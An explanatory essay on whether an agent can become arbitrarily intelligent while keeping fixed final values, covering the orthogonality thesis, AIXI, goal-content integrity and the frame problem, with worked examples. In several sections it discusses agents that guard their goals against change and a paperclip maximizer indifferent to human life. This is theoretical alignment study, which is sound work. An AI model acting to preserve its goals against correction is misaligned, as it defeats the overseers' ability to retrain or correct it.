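# Can an agent be arbitrarily intelligent and still have locked values?

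## What would it mean for an intelligent agent's values to be locked?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs about the world and what it wants. People and many animals are agents, but the standard example in this debate is a machine that wants paperclips. Suppose the machine wants them for no reason and starts with a hobbyist's grasp of metallurgy. It then teaches itself chemistry, physics and economics until it is a better scientist than any human, discarding most of its early beliefs and nearly all of its early methods along the way. Could it still want paperclips at the end, and still for no reason?

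An agent is value-locked if its final values stay the same however much it learns, thinks about itself or changes its own design. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent and still be value-locked. Critics doubt that anything could learn so much without revising what it wants.

The paperclip machine can change in many ways while keeping the same values. It will stop using steel wire once it finds something cheaper, and it may spend ten years on superconductors if it expects them to help it make more paperclips. Its values are locked only if it keeps rating results by the same standard and that standard remains about paperclips.

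### Goals, beliefs and expected utility

The machine wants paperclips for their own sake, which makes paperclips its final goal, or final value. It wants steel only because steel helps to make paperclips, so steel is an instrumental goal. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns because it is still pursuing the same final goal. If the machine stops wanting steel, that is therefore no sign that it has stopped wanting paperclips.

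Decision theorists usually write an agent's values down as a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is rarely sure what an action will lead to, so it weights the utility of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action a, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is the expected utility of the action, and the agent takes the action for which it is highest.

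Suppose each paperclip has a utility of 1 for the machine. Its old press is certain to make 100 paperclips, so its expected utility is 100. A new alloy would yield 300 paperclips if it holds its shape and none otherwise, and the machine gives it a 0.5 chance of holding. The alloy's expected utility is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150, so the machine prefers the alloy.

Before committing itself, the machine bends a sample. A good alloy passes this test nine times in ten and a bad one three times in ten. The sample fails. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the alloy is good:

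P(good | fail) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

Revising probabilities by this rule is called Bayesian updating. The alloy's expected utility is now 0.125 × 300 = 37.5, so the machine goes back to its press. Its decision has changed, but it still values a paperclip at 1, as it did before the test. Expected utility theory separates beliefs from preferences in this way. *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* describes a rational agent as having two parts, beliefs that it updates as it learns and preferences that a utility function can express.

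An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, such as wire, sheets of paper, atoms and prices. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) compares an ontology to a database schema and points out that the most straightforward way to specify a utility function is to fix an ontology first and then assign utilities to things in it. A utility function that counts paperclips, for example, needs an ontology that includes "paperclip". Reflection is an agent's reasoning about its own beliefs, methods and goals. The machine reflects when it asks whether its statistics are any good or whether paperclips are worth making.

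### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the best-known claim about intelligence and values, is that an agent with more or less any final goal could in principle have more or less any level of intelligence. By intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't include wisdom in choosing ends, so calling a paperclip-maximizing machine foolish doesn't refute the thesis.

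The "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom's ideas at Oxford, set slightly different limits. As quoted in *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, he requires that the goals be of feasible complexity and not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence.

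Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, split the claim into two versions in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Under the weak version, some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable, meaning that an agent could feasibly work out how to achieve it. Making the number of apples on a table odd and even at once is not a tractable goal, because no agent could do it.

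On the strong form, the paperclip agent also needs no special twist or defect in its thinking. Joining the goal to the intelligence adds no difficulty beyond that of finding out how to get paperclips. Arbital explains this with a bribe. Imagine that aliens offer you enormous wealth for every paperclip you make. Whatever you could then figure out about making paperclips, or whatever a superintelligent version of you could figure out, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could figure out at least as well. Taylor translates the strong form into lengths of computer code:

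code for the agent ≈ code for its intelligence + code for its goal + a constant

If an intelligent agent needed extra mechanisms to keep some goals, the left side would be larger than the right, and the strong form would be false.

(The words "weak" and "strong" have another use in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). There the strong thesis is that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is compatible in any environment, and the weak thesis is that for nearly every pairing some suitable environment exists. Yudkowsky's distinction is about what the pairing costs the agent, whatever environment the agent is in.)

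Bostrom's axes describe which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. Whether values can be locked is a further question, about whether a single agent can keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips could exist at every level of intelligence. Every such agent might still come to want something else as it became more intelligent, and the very intelligent ones that want paperclips might all have been built that way recently. Bostrom leaves room for this when he allows that there may be "dynamical constraints" on minds that can modify themselves. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, claims that a general AI may well alter its final goal as it learns more about the world. He could be right even if every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible.

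Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis is taking a position on whether goals last. Arbital counts it as evidence against the thesis if an agent has special difficulty with the question "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing U?" for some goals and not for others.

### Senses of "locked"

An agent may have a locked value simply because it does not want to change it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a paperclip maximizer that considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Because it has not yet switched, it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and so it nearly always keeps its current goal. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. However, the agent has this motive only when its current goal favors staying the same. Bostrom notes that if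 part of the utility function takes a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete that part.

A value can also be locked because the agent is unable to change it, whether or not it wants to. For example, an engineer might burn the utility function into a chip that the machine cannot rewrite. Totschnig (2019) means this kind of lock when he says that an agent with a predetermined and immutable goal is not autonomous in the philosopher's sense. But a machine that cannot edit its own chip may still be able to build another machine with a different utility function.

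Neither lock guarantees that the value will keep the same meaning. A goal uses concepts, and an agent's concepts change as it learns. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a more intelligent agent may reach a new understanding of reality in which its old goals turn out to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". One reader of the Arbital entry asked what a paperclip maximizer would do on learning that electrostatic attraction can hold sheets of paper together. The chip would still read "maximize paperclips", but the machine's behavior would depend on whether it counted a static charge as a paperclip. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* (2026) claims that any goal an agent represents to itself gets its meaning from the agent's model of the world. A worm with 302 neurons cannot want a job, because nothing in its model corresponds to one. When an agent's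 ontology changes and the terms of its goal no longer clearly refer to anything, the agent is in an ontological crisis.

In the strictest sense of "locked", the agent never uses the value in its reasoning. An agent that wanted paperclips would reason about physics exactly as it would if it wanted something else. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay against the stronger readings of orthogonality, rejects a similar picture, in which a reflective system's goal is an inert string "sitting in a locked vault outside cognition".

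An agent's values can be locked in one of these senses but not another. The machine in the alloy example was never value-blind, since it used its utility function every time it compared the alloy with the press, but its utility function did not change. A machine that did entirely value-blind physics could still lose its goal if a memory chip failed. Value-locked, as defined at the outset, requires that the value persist and keep its meaning. Whether it also requires value-blind reasoning is a substantive question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

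### Readings of "can be arbitrarily intelligent"

"Arbitrarily intelligent" means that an agent with the locked value can reach any level of intelligence, but "can" is ambiguous. Taylor says the main ambiguity in Bostrom's statement is the phrase "could in principle", since a combination of intelligence and goal may exist in the mathematical sense and still be much less natural, or much less likely, than others.

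The weakest reading is that such an agent is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis implies this, but does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. A logically possible agent may also be impossible to build. For example, AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, is coherent, but no finite computer could run it.

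The claim that someone could build the agent out of real materials goes further than the claim that it could exist in theory. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues separately for both. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist as "theoretical impractical agents such as AIXI", and that they can exist as physically possible agents.

An agent that someone could build might still perform poorly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this point in the discussion below the Arbital entry, asking whether "arbitrarily powerful" included a dumb search running on a colossal amount of computing power. Because physical resources are probably limited, he thought a claim about physically possible agents had to be about efficiency, meaning how much intelligence an agent gets from its resources. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true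 if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about equal in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, with the ratio approaching 1 as the agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though at that level he would at least call it "very likely". Only partway through the exchange did it become clear that they had been assessing different claims.

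The last reading is about which agents are likely to arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* distinguishes logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, from empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary goals of that kind remain a plausible result of real training, self-modification and competition. It accepts the logical claim and rejects the empirical one. Even if its argument succeeds, it shows only that such agents are rare, so describing a possible paperclip maximizer does not refute it.

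### The challenge

The case against locked values begins from the way an agent becomes intelligent in the first place. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An agent becomes more intelligent by updating: it observes, draws conclusions, and revises its concepts and methods.
2. No agent can observe everything or follow up every conclusion, so updating needs judgements of what is important.
3. Judgements of importance depend on the agent's values.
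4. So the agent's values take part in its updating.
5. So the values cannot be sealed off from updating, and an agent that keeps updating without limit will sooner or later revise them as well.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, bases a version of this argument on the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns, has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. An agent that tried to build a complete, value-neutral model of the world before evaluating anything would be overwhelmed, so an agent needs values as "relevance filters". Heylighen concludes that an absolute separation of intelligence from values is highly unrealistic.

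He defines "values" broadly, as systematic preferences, and includes the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry. Many of these might better be called proxies, or stand-ins for a final value, such as a habit of attention or a rough sense of how promising a situation is. A reader of the five steps has to check whether "values" always means final values or sometimes means proxies.

Arbital, which defends orthogonality, concedes that an efficient agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to use computing power on, and that "this choice seems to invoke some ordering". This is most of what steps 2 and 3 require.

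Step 5 is of another kind, because an agent can consult a value without changing it. Write B for the agent's beliefs, V for its final value and e for a new piece of evidence. An update then has two results:

new beliefs = f(B, V, e)

new value = g(B, V, e)

Reasoning uses the value if f depends on V, as when the machine studies alloys rather than poetry because alloys bear on paperclips. Reasoning changes the value if g ever returns something other than V. A value is read-only if f depends on it and g always returns it unchanged, like a file that a program reads but never writes to. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* allows for such a value: it argues that pursuing any goal requires a value ordering, but adds that the final goal "can itself remain axiomatic".

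Steps 1 to 4 are about f, and step 5 is about g. To get from step 4 to step 5, the critic needs a further premise, roughly that an agent's reasoning will eventually rewrite whatever the agent relies on to direct it.

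## Why think any value can be joined to any level of intelligence?

The critic's missing premise was that reasoning eventually changes whatever directs it. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis draw on an old argument that reasoning has no such power. David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He describes a merchant who totals his accounts with someone because he wants to pay his debt and go to market. Without some such desire, the merchant would not care about the total. Hume thought learning that one thing causes another cannot affect people who care about neither.

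Hume did think reason could change a desire that rests on a false belief. A person who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop when he learns his mistake, and a person who wants to do something only as a means to an end will lose interest when he finds that it won't work. But when a passion rests on no false belief, and the person chooses means that will satisfy it, Hume says that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". He therefore found nothing contrary to reason in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". The paperclip machine's desire for steel is like the longing for the fruit, since learning a fact about metal prices can end it. Its desire for paperclips doesn't rest on any belief about what paperclips are good for, so correcting such a belief can't end it.

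Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent is bound to acquire certain beliefs, which would motivate it whatever it wanted before. If Hume is right, no belief can do that. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if believing that torture is wrong always produced some desire to prevent it, an agent with a much stronger standing desire for paperclips would go on making paperclips. An agent might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question, or someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

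The appeal to standing desires preserves the orthogonality thesis but allows an agent's final values to change. The agent in the example behaves as before, but it now wants two things for their own sake, so its final values have changed. Anyone who also wants to argue that the values are locked needs Hume's stronger claim or one of Bostrom's other two suggestions.

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence also lets him avoid disputes about which ends are rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who minds pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this is irrational, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning. He argues similarly that even if everyone who fully grasped moral facts would be motivated by them, a brilliant planner might lack the ability to grasp them.

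### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about problem-solving with his story about the aliens who pay for paperclips. As Arbital explains, anyone who accepted the offer would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and how to find a plan that produces a great many. These are questions of fact that people could tackle in the ordinary way. They would also keep growing food, since they couldn't make many paperclips while starving. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same two questions.

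A goal can be intractable without being contradictory. One example is making a particular hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the universe's quantum state come out as 0 as often as possible. A bribe wouldn't help anyone do this, so Yudkowsky doesn't claim that an agent could pursue this goal well.

Armstrong has a rougher version, with a gun in place of the money. A man with a gun to his head wants to stay alive, so he will put great effort into filling in forms or walking dogs if the gunman demands it, and he is no less intelligent than before. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the man in one machine. A simple subroutine checks progress towards some measurable goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system when progress stops. The rest of the system does the thinking, and its overriding goal is to survive.

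However, the bribed people and the man at gunpoint still have human values, and make paperclips only as a means to wealth or staying alive. Their success shows that planning well for paperclips doesn't require valuing paperclips for their own sake. It is weaker evidence that a mind could plan as well if it valued nothing else. Anton Geraschenko (2016), a sceptic who debated the entry with Yudkowsky in its comments, similarly objected that the argument seemed to be about how hard various goals are to achieve, while the dispute is about how hard they are to hold. Yudkowsky does accept that the strong form would fail if a paperclip maximizer needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless.

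### The other arguments on Yudkowsky's list

Arbital lists the remaining arguments roughly by when people first proposed them and how strong a thesis they support. The oldest is that human minds fill only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that no possible mind wants paperclips has that many chances to be false.

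Yudkowsky admits that this argument works equally well for any other property of a mind. A longer version of the Arbital entry applies it to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Some such minds may well exist but be weak or have other defects. The entry grants that the argument supports only an "ultraweak" form of orthogonality for anyone who finds wanting paperclips as strange as believing 2 + 2 = 5.

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's term for the fact that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same subgoals. It gives us a reply to the worry that an agent without curiosity would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind. If the person raising the worry can see that studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, an agent at least as clever can see it too, so it needs no separate love of science. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to think that the paperclip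 maximizer would be competent, which the size of mind space is not. No similar argument shows that a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 would be competent, and its engineering would presumably suffer.

The argument from reflective stability is about whether the goal would last, and it relies on the motive Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

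Arbital explains why an agent that protects its goals in this way can still revise its beliefs. A person who thinks the sky is green would refuse a pill that would make her think it blue, because she expects it would leave her with a false belief. But she knows that a light sensor would give different readings under a green sky and a blue one, so she has reason to let the reading settle what she believes. The paperclip maximizer has no comparable reason to let a sensor reading settle whether it wants paperclips, because it doesn't expect that doing so would produce more of them. This argument is a direct reply to the idea that whatever drives an agent to revise its beliefs will also drive it to revise its values. It assumes that the agent can tell which of its states are beliefs and which are goals.

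The argument next draws on Hume again, for his remark that writers on morality slide from "is" to "ought" without explanation. Arbital draws only a modest point from this. Sentences about what is better or worse involve some ordering of outcomes, while sentences such as "it is sunny outside" do not, and people can establish the second kind by observation and by reasoning from other facts. "Which action would lead to many paperclips?" is also a question of fact, so a paperclip maximizer could in principle choose its actions by answering only questions of fact. If it took a person apart for her atoms, it would not be disagreeing with her about the value of human life, because it would never have considered the question. This gives a reason to think that an engineer could replace one ordering of outcomes with another without changing the agent's knowledge of the world.

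Yudkowsky also responds to philosophers who would define intelligence to include having reasonable ends. He argues that a machine able to enclose a star in solar collectors would be just as powerful whether or not they called it intelligent.

### One planner for every utility function

The last argument relies on mathematically specified agent designs. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as an optimal agent for an unknown environment.

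AIXI begins without knowing what sort of world it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each one a starting probability, or weight. Environments with shorter programs get exponentially more weight, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, and AIXI then revises the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more. To choose what to do, it scores each possible policy π, a policy being a complete plan for how to act after any observations:

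score of π = Σ w(ν) × (expected utility of following π in environment ν)

Here w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, and the sum runs over all the environments. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score.

Suppose only two environments are left, and the program for the first is two bits shorter. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the first has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The agent can pull a red lever or a green one.

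| | Red lever | Green lever |
|---|---|---|
| First environment (0.8) | 10 paperclips, 0 tacks | 2 paperclips, 6 tacks |
| Second environment (0.2) | 0 paperclips, 5 tacks | 20 paperclips, 1 tack |

If utility is the number of paperclips, red scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and green scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6, so the agent pulls red. If utility is the number of tacks, red scores 1 and green scores 5, so it pulls green. Both calculations use the same weights, 0.8 and 0.2, and the same rule for combining them. The two agents will soon see different things because they pull different levers, but given the same history of actions and observations, they would hold the same beliefs.

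In Hutter's original design, the utility was a sum of rewards that the agent receives along with its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces that sum with a general utility function over the whole history. It proves that a best policy exists as long as the function is continuous, which means roughly that a long enough stretch of the history fixes the utility almost exactly, whatever happens afterwards. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets more utility the longer it waits before pressing a button, but none if it never presses, then whatever day it picks, the next day would be better.

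Unlimited computation makes it easy to separate AIXI's values from the rest of its design. An agent with limited computing power has to decide which hypotheses are worth examining, and critics say its values must affect that decision. AIXI doesn't have to decide, because it "weighs every environment", as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes it. It also scores every policy, so it doesn't need to judge which plans look promising. It uses its utility function only when scoring the policies.

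AIXI is a less perfect example than this makes it sound. No computer could run it, and whether it counts as the most intelligent possible agent depends on the programming language that defines which environments are simple. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a bad choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and AIXI can score close to the minimum if a different language is used to measure intelligence. The user also can't give it just any goal. Arbital warns that AIXI-tl, a computable relative, can only care about direct functions of its sensory data, and that it would be hard to make such a design care about diamonds out in the world. Wyeth and Hutter's version allows more goals, but its utilities are still defined over what the agent does and perceives. Yudkowsky answers that orthogonality requires a suitable design for each goal, not one design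 that suits them all.

Armstrong tries to get from these impossible agents to possible ones. He imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent some goal G and asking it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. He concludes that the most effective AI it could design is the highly intelligent, physically possible agent he was looking for. But the machine that best achieves G might not itself want G, or it might be less capable than the best machine for some other goal.

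His argument about oracles is harder to reject. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If anyone could build one, then an AI with human-level intelligence and goal G could ask it what each action would lead to and choose the action that best serves G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Someone who denies orthogonality therefore has to say that oracles are impossible, or that an agent with the wrong goal couldn't use their predictions.

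### Exceptions that the defenders admit

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples uses a Gödel statement, which is a truth that a given consistent reasoner cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would become if it were more intelligent. If it became that being, it could not prove the statement.

Other goals refer more directly to the agent's intelligence. In an early draft, Armstrong describes one agent that declares "I want to be an idiot!" and another that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. The first is much like Bostrom's mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, and Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent became intelligent. His limit on complexity rules out goals such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Arbital adds goals that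 dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

These exceptions are small, and a desire for paperclips isn't one of them. But the agent that wants to be an idiot has a combination of goal and intelligence that can exist only temporarily.

### Circular preferences

Geraschenko doubted that the exceptions end there. His example was an agent with circular preferences. Suppose it prefers steel clips to brass ones, brass to copper, and copper to steel. If it starts with a copper clip, it will pay a penny to swap copper for brass, another to swap brass for steel, and a third to swap steel for copper. It then has a copper clip again and three fewer pennies. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign steel a higher number than brass, brass a higher number than copper, and copper a higher number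 than steel.

Defenders of the thesis had told Geraschenko that circular preferences don't count as goals. He replied that an agent might face further restrictions once it understood things like symmetry. He thought the thesis unlikely if "any goal" means any goal that our present understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, and a tautology if it means any goal that a powerful agent can have. He was also unpersuaded by the size of mind space, since there are infinitely many integers and none of them has two different prime factorizations.

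Yudkowsky conceded that the size of mind space could seem to support circular preferences, and he called the appeal to it an intuition pump that counteracts sloppy thinking about what "AIs" will want. The version of the list he was defending had six arguments, with Hume's second. He said that from the Gandhi argument onwards, they no longer lend equal support to circular preferences. He also asked why the example mattered, since every conclusion he wanted to draw from orthogonality would still hold if the thesis covered only agents with non-circular preferences. A paperclip maximizer and a friendly AI would both still be possible.

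The reply answers Geraschenko's example but not his general suspicion. He pointed out that the Gandhi argument shows agents trying to preserve their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent might guard its circular preferences carefully and stay poor because of them. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition, which came nine years later, is a mild example of what he predicted, because it restricts goals mathematically in a way that few people would have guessed from the size of mind space. The condition still allows an agent to value paperclips, provided that paperclips in the distant future count for less and less. It also shows how wide a range of goals remains possible for agents with unlimited computation. Geraschenko had objected that such agents are a broader class than the one we care about. Elsewhere in the Arbital discussion, Christiano called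 their probable orthogonality the only robust argument in favor of the thesis, and noted that it didn't address efficiency.

### From a moment to a lifetime

Armstrong says he will not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His argument therefore does not settle whether one agent could keep the same goal while passing through every level of intelligence.

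Two of the defenders' arguments help to fill this gap. The Gandhi argument gives an agent a motive to keep its goal. Armstrong adds that an agent with goal G could build its own more intelligent successor, or improve itself, and would guard against any change in the goal. A critic who denies that the goal can last must claim that all such attempts fail, even when the agent foresees the danger, which Armstrong finds very unlikely. But an agent may want to preserve its goal through a redesign without knowing how, so other researchers have looked for proofs about agents that modify themselves.

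The AIXI example goes further than either argument, because AIXI's goal is permanent by construction. Bayes' rule changes the weights, but no step changes the utility function, so in the earlier notation g always returns V. An agent can therefore keep learning without limit and never revise its values.

But AIXI has its full planning ability from the start and gains only knowledge. It cannot rewrite itself, as Arbital concedes of the simplest designs of this kind, and it never has to choose what to think about. Yudkowsky says there is no known reason why some goals would carry over to agents with limited computing power and others would not. If the critics have such a reason, it has to come from the choices these limited agents make about what to learn.

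## Does deciding what to learn and think about require values?

AIXI can consider every hypothesis. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* describes three robots that can't. The first, R1, needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out, and does so. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and is starting on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The last robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when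 the bomb explodes.

Dennett calls the robots' trouble the frame problem, and Heylighen used it in his case against separating intelligence from values. McCarthy and Hayes, who coined the term, meant a narrower problem about how to represent the effects of actions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started on some course of action.

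Better knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines giving it perfect probabilities for all the effects of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the one about the bomb from all the others before the bomb goes off. Rules about relevance don't help a robot that works by deduction. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky pointed out that adding an axiom to such a system lets it prove more theorems and never prevents it from proving one. R2D1 therefore derives all the useless conclusions and then derives that they are useless. It needs a way to ignore most of its knowledge without looking through it first.

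Which conclusions are useless depends on the robot's goals. If R1D1 had cared only about the decor, its proof about the walls would have been useful. Adam Morton makes the same point about people in *knowing what to think about*. If your car has stalled on the railroad tracks, he says, you shouldn't be pondering the twin primes conjecture. He adds that your aims also affect how you investigate. A teacher who wants to know whether some magnesium powder is pure enough for a classroom demonstration will want a method that gives an answer within half an hour. Someone testing a vaccine ingredient will accept one that takes a week, and may use a completely different method.

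This supports the critic's claims that updating requires judging what is important and that these judgements depend on values. But R2D1's failure also shows that an agent can't make the judgements by comparing each thought with its goal, because it would never finish. Dennett discusses a faster method, which Minsky and Roger Schank developed, of giving a machine a stock of stereotyped situations. Each stereotype comes with habits of attention, so a robot in a room with a bomb would automatically check where the bomb was. Dennett doubts that this is enough. Such machines do well when events fit their stereotypes, but otherwise they blunder on like insects, while people can fall back on a deeper understanding. Still, people plainly use such habits too. A habit of attention is a proxy, and an agent that relies on one needn't consult its final value at the time.

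### What a test is worth

Decision theory explains more exactly why an agent would look into one thing and not another. Suppose the paperclip machine is deciding whether to dig a mine. Mining is worth 10 to the machine if there is iron in the ground and −6 if there isn't, and the machine gives each possibility a probability of one half. Leaving the site alone is worth 0.

If the machine has to decide now, mining has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, so it mines. If it can first run a test that is always right, then half the time the test will find iron, and the machine will mine and gain 10. The other half of the time it won't mine and will gain 0. Its expected utility with the test is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The test therefore raises its expected utility by 5 − 2 = 3, so the machine should run the test as long as doing so uses up no more than 3 units of utility.

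In general, let a be an action, s a possible state of the world and r a possible result of the test. Then:

without the test: max over a of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

with the test: Σ P(r) × [max over a of Σ P(s | r) × U(a, s)]

The value of information is the difference between the two lines. On the first line, the agent chooses one action without knowing the result, and on the second it chooses an action for each result.

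A test can change an agent's beliefs and still be worth nothing, if no result would change what the agent does. Mining has a positive expected utility whenever the probability of iron is above 0.375, because 10 × 0.375 = 6 × 0.625. Suppose a test is right only 60% of the time. A bad result lowers the probability of iron from 0.5 to 0.4, which is still above 0.375, so the machine would mine anyway.

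The same tests are worth different amounts to agents with different utilities. A second miner might lose 60 on a dry hole, perhaps because digging would ruin something it cares about, and a third agent might have no interest in iron or digging.

| Test | Miner that loses 6 | Miner that loses 60 | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
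| Right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious miner would pay more than the first for a perfect test, but nothing for one that is right 80% of the time, since it would still be too worried to dig after a good result. The indifferent agent wouldn't pay for any test. But if all three happened to see a good result from the 80% test, they would all raise their probability of iron to 0.8. Their utilities affect which tests they would pay for, but not how they update on a result, because Bayes' rule doesn't include utilities.

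The agents in the table could also have the same final goal and differ in their curiosity, or share their curiosity despite having different final goals. For example, a machine that wanted tacks could have the same use for iron as the paperclip machine, and would then place the same value on every test.

### Which thought to have next

An agent can also learn by thinking about what it has already seen. Suppose the machine has a file of survey readings from the site but hasn't analyzed them. An ideal reasoner would know at once what the readings implied, but the machine has to work it out. Until it does, it gives iron a probability of one half, and an hour of arithmetic could change that without any new observation. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change in this way "dynamic probabilities."

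The machine can work out the value of this computation as it did the value of the test, treating the possible answers as it treated the possible test results. If the analysis is sure to give the right answer, it is worth 3 before subtracting any loss from delay. If an hour's delay loses 1, the net value is 2. If the machine could instead spend the hour improving its drill for a net gain of 1.5, it should do the analysis first.

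In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms shows that the mathematics of learning from experiments also applies to learning by thought alone, as long as the agent trusts the thinking it is about to do. Roughly, this means that if the machine supposes it will end up giving iron a probability of 0.8, then under that supposition it gives iron a probability of 0.8 now.

This brings back R2D1's problem, though. The machine had to do some arithmetic to find that the analysis was worth more than the drill, and it could have calculated whether that arithmetic was worth doing, and so on. Morton thinks an intelligent person would very rarely gain by reflecting in this way. Reflection takes up working memory, which tends to be scarcest when reflection would be most useful. He compares the situation to a fire that everyone has gone to fight. Someone might usefully check that it isn't a false alarm, but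 nobody can be spared.

In his view, people who are good at knowing when to stop and think have built up a large memory of typical situations, as chess players do, and they recognize new cases as resembling old ones. They can't inspect this skill or adjust it on the spot. A machine with limited computing power would presumably need something similar. It might have learned over many years that checking survey data tends to lead to more paperclips, and would now check the data without calculating anything. Its final value would have shaped this habit, but the machine wouldn't consult that value when deciding to follow it.

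### Do values affect the answers?

In these examples, the agent uses its values to choose its questions. Richard Rudner thought this was too weak a reason for saying that science involves value judgements, because his opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts. So in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he looked for values inside the scientific method itself.

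Rudner argued that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the problem in this form at all.

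If Rudner is right, two agents with the same evidence can properly reach different conclusions because they value different things. If both miners above saw the same test and put the probability of iron at 0.8, the first might accept that there is iron and the cautious one might not.

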